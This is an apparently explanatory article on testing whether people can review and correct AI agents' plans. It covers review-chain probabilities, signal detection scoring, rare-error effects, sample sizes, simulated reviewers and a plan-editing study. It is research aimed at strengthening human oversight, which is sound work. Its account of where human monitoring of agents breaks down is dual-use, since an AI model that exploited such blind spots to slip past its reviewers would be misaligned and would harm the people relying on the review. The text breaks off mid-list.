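# Testing whether people can review and correct an AI agent's plans before it is deployed

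## Why the reviewer has to be tested along with the agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, browsing the web or paying for something. Many agents first propose a plan, which is a list of steps, and some stop along the way to ask a person for permission. This person is the reviewer, often simply the user, who may approve, change or reject what the agent proposes. Developers often justify releasing an agent partly by arguing that the reviewer will stop its serious mistakes. Testers can run experiments before release to find out whether people can do this with a particular agent and interface.

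### Buying museum tickets with an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to get tickets for two adults and a child at two local museums next Saturday. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also uses museum tickets to explain what a reviewer can do in Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype that Microsoft Research built to study how people oversee agents.

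The user types the request, and Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) returns a plan in plain English. For the tickets, the plan might be to find each museum's ticket page, choose Saturday tickets for three people, and check out. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. Before that, the user can rewrite or delete a step, or send a message asking for a different plan, such as one that uses the museums' own websites and avoids resellers. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had only two steps, so many choices that could go wrong, such as which day to pick in the calendar or which ticket type to buy, never appear in the plan.

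While the plan is running, one half of the screen shows the agent's browser live and the other half shows a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. The user can pause the agent, type a new instruction, or take over the browser and pick the date by hand.

Some actions trigger an approval request, which asks the reviewer to allow that one action. In Magentic-UI, the developer labels each type of action beforehand as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and for clicking a button a language model judges whether to ask the user. Users can also set the system to ask before every action, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*.

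In the ticket example, a click on a day in a calendar belongs to the "maybe" group, and the judging model could reasonably let it run without asking the user. If the agent clicks Sunday by mistake, the user may not be asked to approve anything until payment, several screens later. The user is much more likely to catch the error if the payment screen shows the word "Sunday", which depends on the interface.

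The interface also changes between versions. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* presents the May 2026 successor, which still lets users take over the browser and requires their explicit approval at critical points. But the new system plans incrementally, and its designers adjusted when the browsing model pauses for user input, so that it fills in ordinary forms without stopping. The same user with the same museum task could therefore get different requests than a year earlier. A test result applies to a particular combination of person, agent and interface, and may not hold if any of them changes.

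### The chain of review

Suppose the agent did click Sunday, and the user approved the first museum's payment without noticing. A second request then appears, for the other museum. Six things now have to go right for review to prevent the harm. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Link | In the ticket example | Probability | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person looks | Reads the second payment request before clicking | 0.90 | 0.90 |
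| The person understands | Takes in that these tickets are for Sunday | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The person judges correctly | Realises that Sunday is the wrong day | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| The person makes a correction | Rejects the payment and asks for Saturday | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| The agent follows it | Buys Saturday tickets and does not return to Sunday | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| The earlier damage can be undone | The first museum exchanges or refunds its tickets | 0.80 | 0.42 |

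The whole chain succeeds only 42% of the time, although most product teams would probably be pleased with each of these figures. Improving one link helps less than one might hope. If the agent followed every correction, that rate would rise to 47%. Even flawless judgement at the third link would bring it only to 52%.

Multiplying the figures is exact if each one is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier links held. Testers will often have figures from separate experiments on each link instead, perhaps with different people and tasks. Multiplying those figures assumes that the links fail independently, which is doubtful because a tired user both looks less and understands less, and an obscure error is hard both to see and to judge.

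Suppose a chain has six links that each hold 90% of the time. The whole chain holds 53% of the time if the links fail independently, 90% if they all fail on the same tenth of cases, and only 40% if no two ever fail on the same case. Testing each link separately therefore shows only that the chain holds between 40% and 90% of the time. The way to narrow that range is to run the chain from end to end with real people.

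In the table, the reviewer also has only one chance to catch an error, whereas an interface like Magentic-UI offers several, in the plan, the approval requests and the final trace. Two independent chances, each catching 42% of errors, would together catch about 66%. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because someone who misreads the plan will carry that misreading into the later requests. The sixth link also does not apply when the person catches the error before any money has moved, which is a good reason to catch errors early.

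### What a benchmark of the agent leaves out

Developers usually measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. One of them, WebVoyager, has 643 tasks on live websites such as Booking.com, and Magentic-UI completed 82.2% of them. To get that figure, Mozannar and colleagues let the plan go ahead without anyone accepting it, gave the agent nobody to ask for help, and had the software approve every action automatically. This is a sensible way to compare agents, but it leaves out every step that involves a person.

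If two products both score 82% on a benchmark, each gets about 18 tasks in 100 wrong. If reviewers stop and repair 20% of the first product's errors and 60% of the second's, the first leaves roughly 14 bad results per 100 tasks and the second roughly 7.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that most benchmarks measure whether an agent working alone reaches a given output, and that few evaluations study human oversight. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat reliability as depending on observation, decisions, execution, memory, tools and oversight together. They do so because a mistake that would usually remain text in a chat can delete a file or make an unintended transfer in live software.

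Mozannar and colleagues tried using a language model as the reviewer on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing, files and code. The agent, Magentic-UI, completed 30.3% of the tasks without a user and 42.6% with a simulated user running on a stronger model. It completed 51.9% with a simulated user that ran on the same model as the agent but had notes on how a person had solved each task. The agent asked this second user for help in only 10% of tasks, though it relied on that user for the final answer in 18%.

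So a little outside knowledge can help a lot. Mozannar and colleagues think real people would add at least this much, because a person can intervene at any moment without waiting for the agent to ask. That holds for an attentive, well-informed person but not for people in general, because the simulated user only gave feedback on plans, answered when the agent got stuck and filled in when the agent produced no answer. It never had to notice, unprompted and while busy with something else, that a confident answer was wrong, which is the whole difficulty in the ticket example.

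### Older findings about people who watch machines

The suspicion that people might be bad at reviewing and correcting automated systems is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. The irony is that a more advanced system may depend more on the operator's contribution, while automation takes away what the operator needs to make it.

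A person's ability to step in depends partly on skill, which decays without use, and partly on a working picture of what the process is doing right now, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A user who switches back from another window to answer an approval request doesn't have that time to prepare.

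Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, according to laboratory work from 1950 cited by Bainbridge. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" must be at least as easy to do absent-mindedly. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer is there because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. The person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

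Later terms cover much of the same ground. Complacency means checking a machine less carefully after it has worked well for a while. Bainbridge had already observed that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's advice without verifying it, or even when other information in front of them contradicts it.

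Skitka tested both with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and some also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. When the aid gave no prompt for six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments showed was wrong, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

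The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%, and still made errors by relying on it, so warning reviewers that the agent can make mistakes may not help much. The group with the aid also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. A team's average score can therefore rise while its ability to catch the machine's failures falls, and a test that reports only the average won't show this.

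Situation awareness means noticing and understanding what is happening that matters to the task. People tend to lose it when they move from doing a job to watching it being done. In an experiment with an automated navigation task, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these findings apply strongly to people using AI agents. Users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces intermediate output faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues also hold that extended use wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and coding tools. Bainbridge's paper is also an argument, based on industrial experience, and Skitka tested students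 on tasks other than booking. Someone buying museum tickets through an agent differs from a plant operator in ways that could help: the task is short, they know what they want, and they are spending their own money. The older work gives good reason to expect weaknesses in human review, but little evidence of how serious they are for a given agent.

It does give a reason not to assume that a better agent solves the problem. In the invented example, where the chain holds 42% of the time, an agent that errs on 10% of tasks leaves 5.8% of tasks ending badly. If the agent's error rate is halved and the reviewer stays equally alert, 2.9% end badly. If the reviewer sees fewer errors and so looks only half as often, the figure is about 4%. This is still an improvement, but roughly a third of the expected gain is lost, and a benchmark of the agent alone would not show that loss.

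### Errors and preferences

Besides catching the agent's mistakes, people use review to tell the agent things it could not have known. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to look on Amazon is reasonable, but this user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, so the user edits the plan. In their trials with real users, people who edited plans did so mostly to add preferences.

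It can be hard to tell an agent's error from a detail the user left out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that Magentic-UI consistently priced tickets to the Seattle Children's Museum as if the user lived in Washington State, and tickets to the Seattle Aquarium as if the user did not. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site requires users to tick a box to claim residency. The museum price is wrong for a visitor from Oregon, and the aquarium price is wrong for a local. Only the user knows where they live, and they may not think to mention it. Preferences also change during the task, such as when a user sees the options and decides that Sunday would be fine after all.

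Users review plans both to catch mistakes and to state preferences, and these two uses need different tests. A tester who puts a wrong date in a plan knows the right one, so they can count how many people catch the error. Only the user knows their own preferences, so the tester should check whether the interface drew them out in time and whether the agent acted on them. Mistakes will probably become rarer as agents improve, but even a skilled agent can't know where the family lives if nobody has said so. A test that counts every edit to a plan as successful oversight would overstate how well people catch mistakes. It would give full marks to a user who replaces the reseller with the museum's own website but then pays for tickets for Sunday, the wrong day.

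## How to design and score a test of human review

Testers can count how many mistakes people catch only if they know where the mistakes are, and records of ordinary use rarely include that information. So testers plant known mistakes in some of an agent's plans, approval requests or results, leave the rest correct, and record what people do with each.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses how testing might work under the European Union's AI Act, with methods likely to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. A checklist would take less work and can confirm that the approve and reject buttons exist, but an experiment is needed to measure how often reviewers wrongly approve or reject a plan.

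### Building the test

Testers start with tasks that have a known right answer. For the museum tickets, a written brief specifies two adults and a child, Saturday, the museums' own websites, and a family that lives in Oregon. Without that last detail, nobody could say which aquarium price was correct. However, people probably care less about an imaginary Saturday than about their own. Testers can restore some of that interest by asking participants for their real preferences beforehand and planting an error that violates one of them.

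When a decision has no right answer, a test can randomise which option the agent favours and measure how often people follow it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty practitioners of causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, work with an AI coding agent that argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On the analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it had no influence. This measures how far people defer to an agent, but not whether they would catch a mistake.

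The next step is to plant errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built every item in two versions that differ only in the recommendation. In one item, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The sound version recommends a restaurant that meets all the requirements, while the flawed version recommends a more expensive one. Both versions include a customer review complaining about an $80 meal at the more expensive restaurant. If half of the participants see each version, the tester can compare responses to the same task with and without the error. Chen and colleagues used language models as the reviewers, but the method suits people just as well.

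They also kept the evidence of the error on screen, so that a careful reviewer could always find it. Real interfaces don't always show the evidence. A payment screen, for example, may leave out the day of the visit. A tester should therefore include such cases, but report them separately, because they require a change to the screen and training the reviewer won't help.

Planted errors should resemble the ones the agent really makes, so its own failed runs are the best place to find them. People who invent errors tend to change something already in the plan, such as a date or price, and more easily forget to leave something out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions. A similar error in the museum trip would be a plan that never adds the child's ticket.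 Litvak also notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the same uncertainty applies to any test that uses invented errors.

The sound cases need as much care. Some should look odd but be right, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of people who check AI work. For example, the agent might plan to buy a family ticket for four for a group of three because it costs less than three single tickets. The tester also has to make sure that the sound cases really are sound, which is hard with a live agent because it may make mistakes. One solution is to replay a recorded run up to the moment of review and then hand over to the live agent, so that it can respond to a correction.

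Participants should resemble the eventual users, above all in how well they know the subject. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced flawed code. Better programmers fixed more of the hidden defects, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A team that tests an accounting agent on its own engineers will therefore learn little about how well accountants would review the agent's plans.

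Participants should not know which behaviour the tester is measuring. They can know that they are in a study, as in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. It is hard to keep the measured behaviour hidden for long. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. It is better to withhold scores until the end and to report separately how people handled the first planted error, before they had reason to expect another.

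For each case, the tester records the decision, any repair, the time taken and what the person opened or checked. A rejection alone doesn't show that the reviewer found the error. Someone may reject a plan to buy tickets for the wrong day only because they dislike the seller. Chen and colleagues count a "right-reason hit" when the reviewer names the requirement that the error broke. For agents, the tester should also check the final state, because a reviewer who spots the wrong day but ends up with no tickets has caught the error without repairing it. Review time matters on sound cases too, because they presumably make up most of an agent's work and will take up most of the reviewing time.

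### Why the catch rate is not enough

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five language models judged 19 tasks, and their combined catch rate stayed above 99% however detailed a trace came with the recommendation. But in the model most affected by the traces, the false rejection rate rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with a detailed one. That model would have seemed nearly flawless on a test that counted only catches, even though it was rejecting almost all the good work.

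Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates a reviewer's ability to tell flawed work from sound work from their general readiness to reject. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the human monitoring of AI systems as a problem of this kind. In the theory, every plan gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions from sound plans form a bell curve, those from flawed plans form another of the same width a little further along, and the reviewer rejects anything beyond a certain threshold. If H is the catch rate and F is the false rejection rate, then:

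d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell flawed plans from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is positive for reviewers reluctant to reject plans and negative for those who reject them readily.

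Suppose three reviewers each see 20 flawed and 80 sound plans.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Ben | 17 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| Cleo | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

For Ana, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.1) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.53. Cleo has the same catch rate as Ana but does no better than chance at telling good plans from bad ones. Ben catches far more errors than Ana because he rejects more plans, but he is hardly any better at telling good plans from bad ones. If Ana had used an old interface and Ben a new one, the product team might have taken the 25-point gain in the catch rate as an improvement, when people had only become more suspicious.

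Overall accuracy doesn't help much either. Ana is right about 84 plans in 100, but someone who approved every plan without reading it would be right about 80. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that the way an AI system presents its advice can move people's thresholds, and so change which errors they make, without changing their overall performance.

The formulas give no finite value when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common fix adds one half to each count and one to each total, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. With only a few planted errors, the fix largely determines d′. Five catches out of five, for example, become 0.917. Testers should also publish H and F with d′ and c, because the formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and testers can't check that assumption from one pair of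 rates.

### When errors are rare

In Ana's test, 20% of the plans were flawed. Suppose that in real use only 1% are. Out of 1,000 plans, 10 are flawed, and she rejects 6 of them. The other 990 are sound, and she rejects 99 of those. Only 6 of her 105 rejections are correct, or about 6%, compared with 60% in the test. Her ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones hasn't changed, but nearly all her objections are now false alarms, and a person in that position might well stop objecting.

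The error rate also affects whether it is worth rejecting plans as readily as Ben does. In the test, he caught 5 more errors than Ana and rejected 16 more sound plans, or about 3 more sound plans rejected for each extra error caught. If only 1% of plans contained errors, that ratio would be about 79 to 1. That may still be worthwhile if the error is a payment to the wrong account, but hardly if it is a slightly worse seat.

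These calculations assume that people's H and F stay the same when errors become rare, which is probably false. In visual search, where people look for a target among other items, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

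*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a higher c), by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. If rarity pushed Ana's c from 0.51 to 1.0, she would catch 41% of the flawed plans, down from 60%, and wrongly reject about 4% of the sound ones. A test with many flawed plans would therefore overestimate the share she would catch when they are rare.

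The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Some researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, a short session with a researcher in the room might hide the problem altogether.

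It is also unclear how large the effect is for people who read plans, since all of this work concerns looking for things in images or displays. The size may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Users of agents seldom get such prompt feedback, and may only learn about the Sunday tickets when they arrive at the museum. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift is reversed, and people flag more borderline cases as real ones become rare. I expect rare errors to lower catch rates in agent review too, but the size of the drop in baggage screening is not a sound estimate of how much.

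It is safest to measure catch rates at more than one error rate. One part of the test can contain many errors, which gives a good estimate of d′ with fewer reviews. People need to review 300 plans to meet 60 flawed ones at an error rate of 20%, but 6,000 at a rate of 1%. Another part can place a single error deep in a long run of sound work and divide the reviewing among many people. The part with rare errors should come first, or use different people. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, which also raised false alarms. Starting with the part that has many errors could likewise leave people unusually alert for the rest of the test.

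### How many people and how many trials

Ana's 12 catches out of 20 leave her catch rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. A perfect score also leaves uncertainty. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n and is known as the "rule of three". With no misses in 60 trials, the miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%. To lower the limit to 1%, testers need about 300 trials without a miss.

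The limit depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the 60 trials come from six people who each saw ten flawed plans. Someone who reads one plan carefully will probably read the next one carefully too, so ten trials from one person provide less information than one trial from each of ten people. In the extreme case, where each person either always catches errors or never does, the test has only six independent observations and the limit is 39%.

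The right figure is somewhere between these two. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between two trials by the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 60 trials count as about 16 independent ones, and the limit is around 17%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test without any misses, because everyone scored the same, and so has to take it from earlier studies or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

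The test also needs a variety of planted errors. If sixty people all catch the same wrong date, that shows only that people notice that wrong date. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, a spread that had not shown up in the pilot sessions. With only a handful of planted errors, swapping one for another could change the main result. Extra money is better spent on more people and more kinds of error than on more trials per person, and the analysis should allow for variation between people and between errors.

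Pooling the answers of people with different thresholds before calculating d′ makes the group look less perceptive than its members. Ana and Ben together reject 29 of 40 flawed plans and 32 of 160 sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.44, lower than either has alone. If each person sees enough cases, it is better to calculate d′ for each person and then average the results.

### What people say, do and achieve

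Testers often ask people how confident they were or how much they trusted the agent. These answers are useful, but they can't replace counting the errors people fixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully, so testers relying only on a satisfaction survey would have judged the interface a success.

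People may not know what influenced them. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' study, participants mostly followed the agent's randomly assigned preference, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) accordingly treats trust, an attitude people report, separately from reliance, which shows in their behaviour.

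The checks users make are better evidence of how well they review a plan than their opinion of their own checking, but they don't show whether users correct the errors. A user can open the screenshot of the calendar and look at it for ten seconds without taking in the date. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separately score what people believe about their checking, which checks they make and whether they fix the defect. When an error gets through, comparing the three scores helps to identify why. A user who never opened the calendar may need a more prominent date, while one who opened it and felt sure that it showed Saturday may need the day of the week written out.

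### Simulated reviewers

So far, there is only poor evidence that language models behave enough like people to replace human reviewers in these tests. A model would be faster, since it can review thousands of plans overnight. Human studies are slow, and the interface may change before the results are in.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with results from 50 people who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The closest model differed from the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It was also worse at predicting how reliance differs between subjects, such as mathematics and law, than assuming that the subject made no difference, with an error of 8.3 points compared with 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters,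 well behind the best current ones, and compared them with a single human study.

Using a more capable model may not make a simulated reviewer more realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of how closely behaviour and ratings matched those of humans, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made an error, they tended to change course quietly where people would push back, which is a serious flaw in a substitute for a human reviewer.

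An agent's success rate can also depend on which model plays the user, varying by up to 9 points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so a team that relied on them could overlook problems that affect those speakers most.

Models explicitly told to audit can catch far more errors than people do, as the catch rates of over 99% in the restaurant experiment suggest, so testers can't assume that simulators are always too lenient and correct for that. Models and people also miss different things. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking AI-written clinical notes were especially likely to miss omissions. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions and factual errors about equally often,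 a quarter to a third of each. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only indicative, but it suggests that no single discount would turn a model's catch rate into a human one.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model that reviewed drafts checked more of them as the stated error rate rose, as one would hope a person would. The paper states that this is not direct evidence about people. A team that already has human results for one version of its product can test whether a simulator of human reviewers would have predicted them for each kind of error. The team should not rely on the simulator for the next version unless it would have.

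Simulated reviewers are more useful for preparing a test. They can reveal planted errors that aren't visible on the screen, supposedly sound plans that contain a real mistake, and gaps in the logging. They can also send the agent thousands of corrections to check whether it follows them, since that depends less on human attention. The wording of these corrections still matters, because Zhou and colleagues found that simulators tend to give complete information up front, which people often don't. Replaying corrections that real users typed in earlier sessions avoids this problem.

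## Whether people understand a plan and can improve it

A reviewer who reads an agent's plan can catch a mistake before the agent acts, when correcting it takes only a few words. The reviewer has to understand what the agent will do once they accept the plan, and be able to change the plan without making it worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al.) tested both abilities with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment.

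### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

The agent wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of steps, then turned each top-level step into exactly one action, such as a payment or a flight search. He and colleagues varied whether people could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. Independently, they varied whether the agent carried out the plan alone or people checked each action and could correct or replace it. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

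People who edited plans could add, delete, or rewrite steps, or split one top-level step into two. They could click a button to see which actions the agent could take. They earned a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result, so they had much less to lose than someone making a real payment.

The plans for exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a TV repair were flawed, while those for setting alarms, booking flights and organising a trip to Japan were sound. People in a pilot study had rated the first three tasks as riskier than the others, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a risky task.

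The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. A plan got 1 if it left out part of the task, 2 if it covered the task but broke the tool's format, 3 if a step implied the wrong action, 4 if details were missing or wrong, and 5 if it was complete and correct. They also asked people whether they trusted that executing the plan could give a correct outcome. From the two answers they calculated calibrated trust (CT):

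CT = 1 if the person trusts a plan that scores 5, or distrusts a plan that scores below 5

CT = 0 otherwise

Across the four groups, average calibrated trust ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on tasks with sound plans, but from 0.03 to 0.27 on tasks with flawed plans. The overall average was 0.50, the score someone would get by trusting all six original plans without reading them.

The people who couldn't edit plans give the clearest comparison, because they all saw the same six plans. They distrusted about 13% of both the flawed plans and the sound ones, so their d′, a signal-detection measure of how well they told the two apart, was about zero.

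### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one to try to improve it. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times.

Editing clearly helped with the currency task, where the average plan score rose from 2.0 to about 2.35, though the share of correct results rose from zero to only 10% to 13%. The credit card plan barely changed and the TV repair plan got slightly worse.

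All three sound plans got worse after people edited them. The alarm plan, for example, fell from a perfect 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and correct results fell from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. Over all six tasks, average plan quality fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in one editing group and 3.7 in the other. The harm may be a little greater than these figures show, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

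People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than people who only received them, and they were less confident in the plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The damage to the alarm plan also affected calibrated trust, which was significantly lower among people who could edit. The formula uses the plan's score after editing, so someone who spoils a sound plan and still trusts it moves from 1 to 0, even if their ability to judge the agent's plans hasn't changed. A tester should therefore ask about trust both before and after editing.

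### Problems with the measure

The calibrated trust scores suggest that people can barely detect flaws in plans, but the flaws were unusual, and none resembled a wrong date or amount.

The currency plan listed both transactions the user wanted but put them under one top-level step. The agent performed only one action per top-level step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Someone who read the plan as ordinary English would have found nothing missing. The fix was to split the step, as participants had learned to do in a tutorial.

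The TV repair plan ended with a step to send the user the reservation number. The agent had no action for sending anything, and in the run that He and colleagues show, it requested the same repair twice. The step looks like a courtesy, and only a reader who had studied the agent's list of actions would have had reason to delete it.

In the credit card task, the user gives only the last five digits of the card. He et al. count the plan as flawed because it has no step for looking up the full number, and they write in their appendix that the agent can't complete the task correctly without that step. But in their results, the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened. People who said they trusted this plan were therefore scored as wrong under the formula, even though they were usually right about the outcome.

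By contrast, the plan for the trip to Japan scored 5, and everyone who trusted it got full marks under the formula. But the agent then usually chose the wrong itinerary, and only 6% of the results were correct.

The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene in its execution. I used the calibrated trust scores to calculate the share who trusted each plan.

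| Task | Plan score | Calibrated trust | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0.11 | 89% | 0% |
| Repay credit card | 3 | 0.21 | 79% | 78% |
| Book TV repair | 3 | 0.10 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 0.94 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 0.87 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5 | 0.81 | 81% | 6% |

People's trust varied little from task to task, although calibrated trust varied widely. Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. This contrast doesn't depend on where the researchers drew the line between sound and flawed plans, so it is stronger evidence than the calibrated trust scores.

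People did better once they saw what the agent had done. In the currency task, where every result in this group was wrong, only 11% distrusted the plan but 48% distrusted the execution. Many people could apparently recognise a missing transaction in the results, though they hadn't foreseen it from the plan. They didn't understand how the text would turn into actions, and a test of plan review should measure that understanding directly.

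### What carries over to newer agents

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so its error rates are out of date. Even when a plan scored 5, the agent carried it out correctly only about two thirds of the time. Newer models also write far fewer faulty plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote 200 plans for the same set of questions. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5.

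The findings about people should hold for longer. Newer agents write at least as fluently, so there is little reason to think readers now find it easier to tell a good plan from one that only sounds plausible, and checking and editing a plan still takes effort. The damage from editing is less likely to apply to current agents, because some of it came from a rigid format, and a current agent would probably cope with a clumsily worded step.

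As agents improve, fewer of their plans are flawed, so editing has fewer plans to repair and more to damage. Suppose that 25 plans in 1,000 are flawed, the rate for GPT-5-mini, and that editing changes results as it did in *Plan-Then-Execute*. If all the flawed plans were as repairable as the currency plan, editing would repair about 3 of them and damage between 30 and 95 of the 975 sound ones. The damage estimate is uncertain because only the alarm task showed a statistically reliable drop in correct results, and it is probably too high for a modern agent. But even a much lower rate of damage could outweigh the repairs when nearly all plans are sound, which is a reason to test editing on sound plans as well as flawed ones.

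### Better tools for editing

Perhaps people would improve plans more if editing were easier. He, Kim and colleagues built a prototype called AMBIPOM to study this. It handles plans for several specialised agents, which search the web, write code, do mathematics or answer commonsense questions. It shows each plan as a diagram in which boxes represent subtasks and arrows represent the results that one subtask passes to another.

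They describe every edit by three properties:

- **Mode:** whether the person changes the diagram directly or describes the change in words.
- **Scope:** whether a request in words applies to the whole plan or only to selected boxes.
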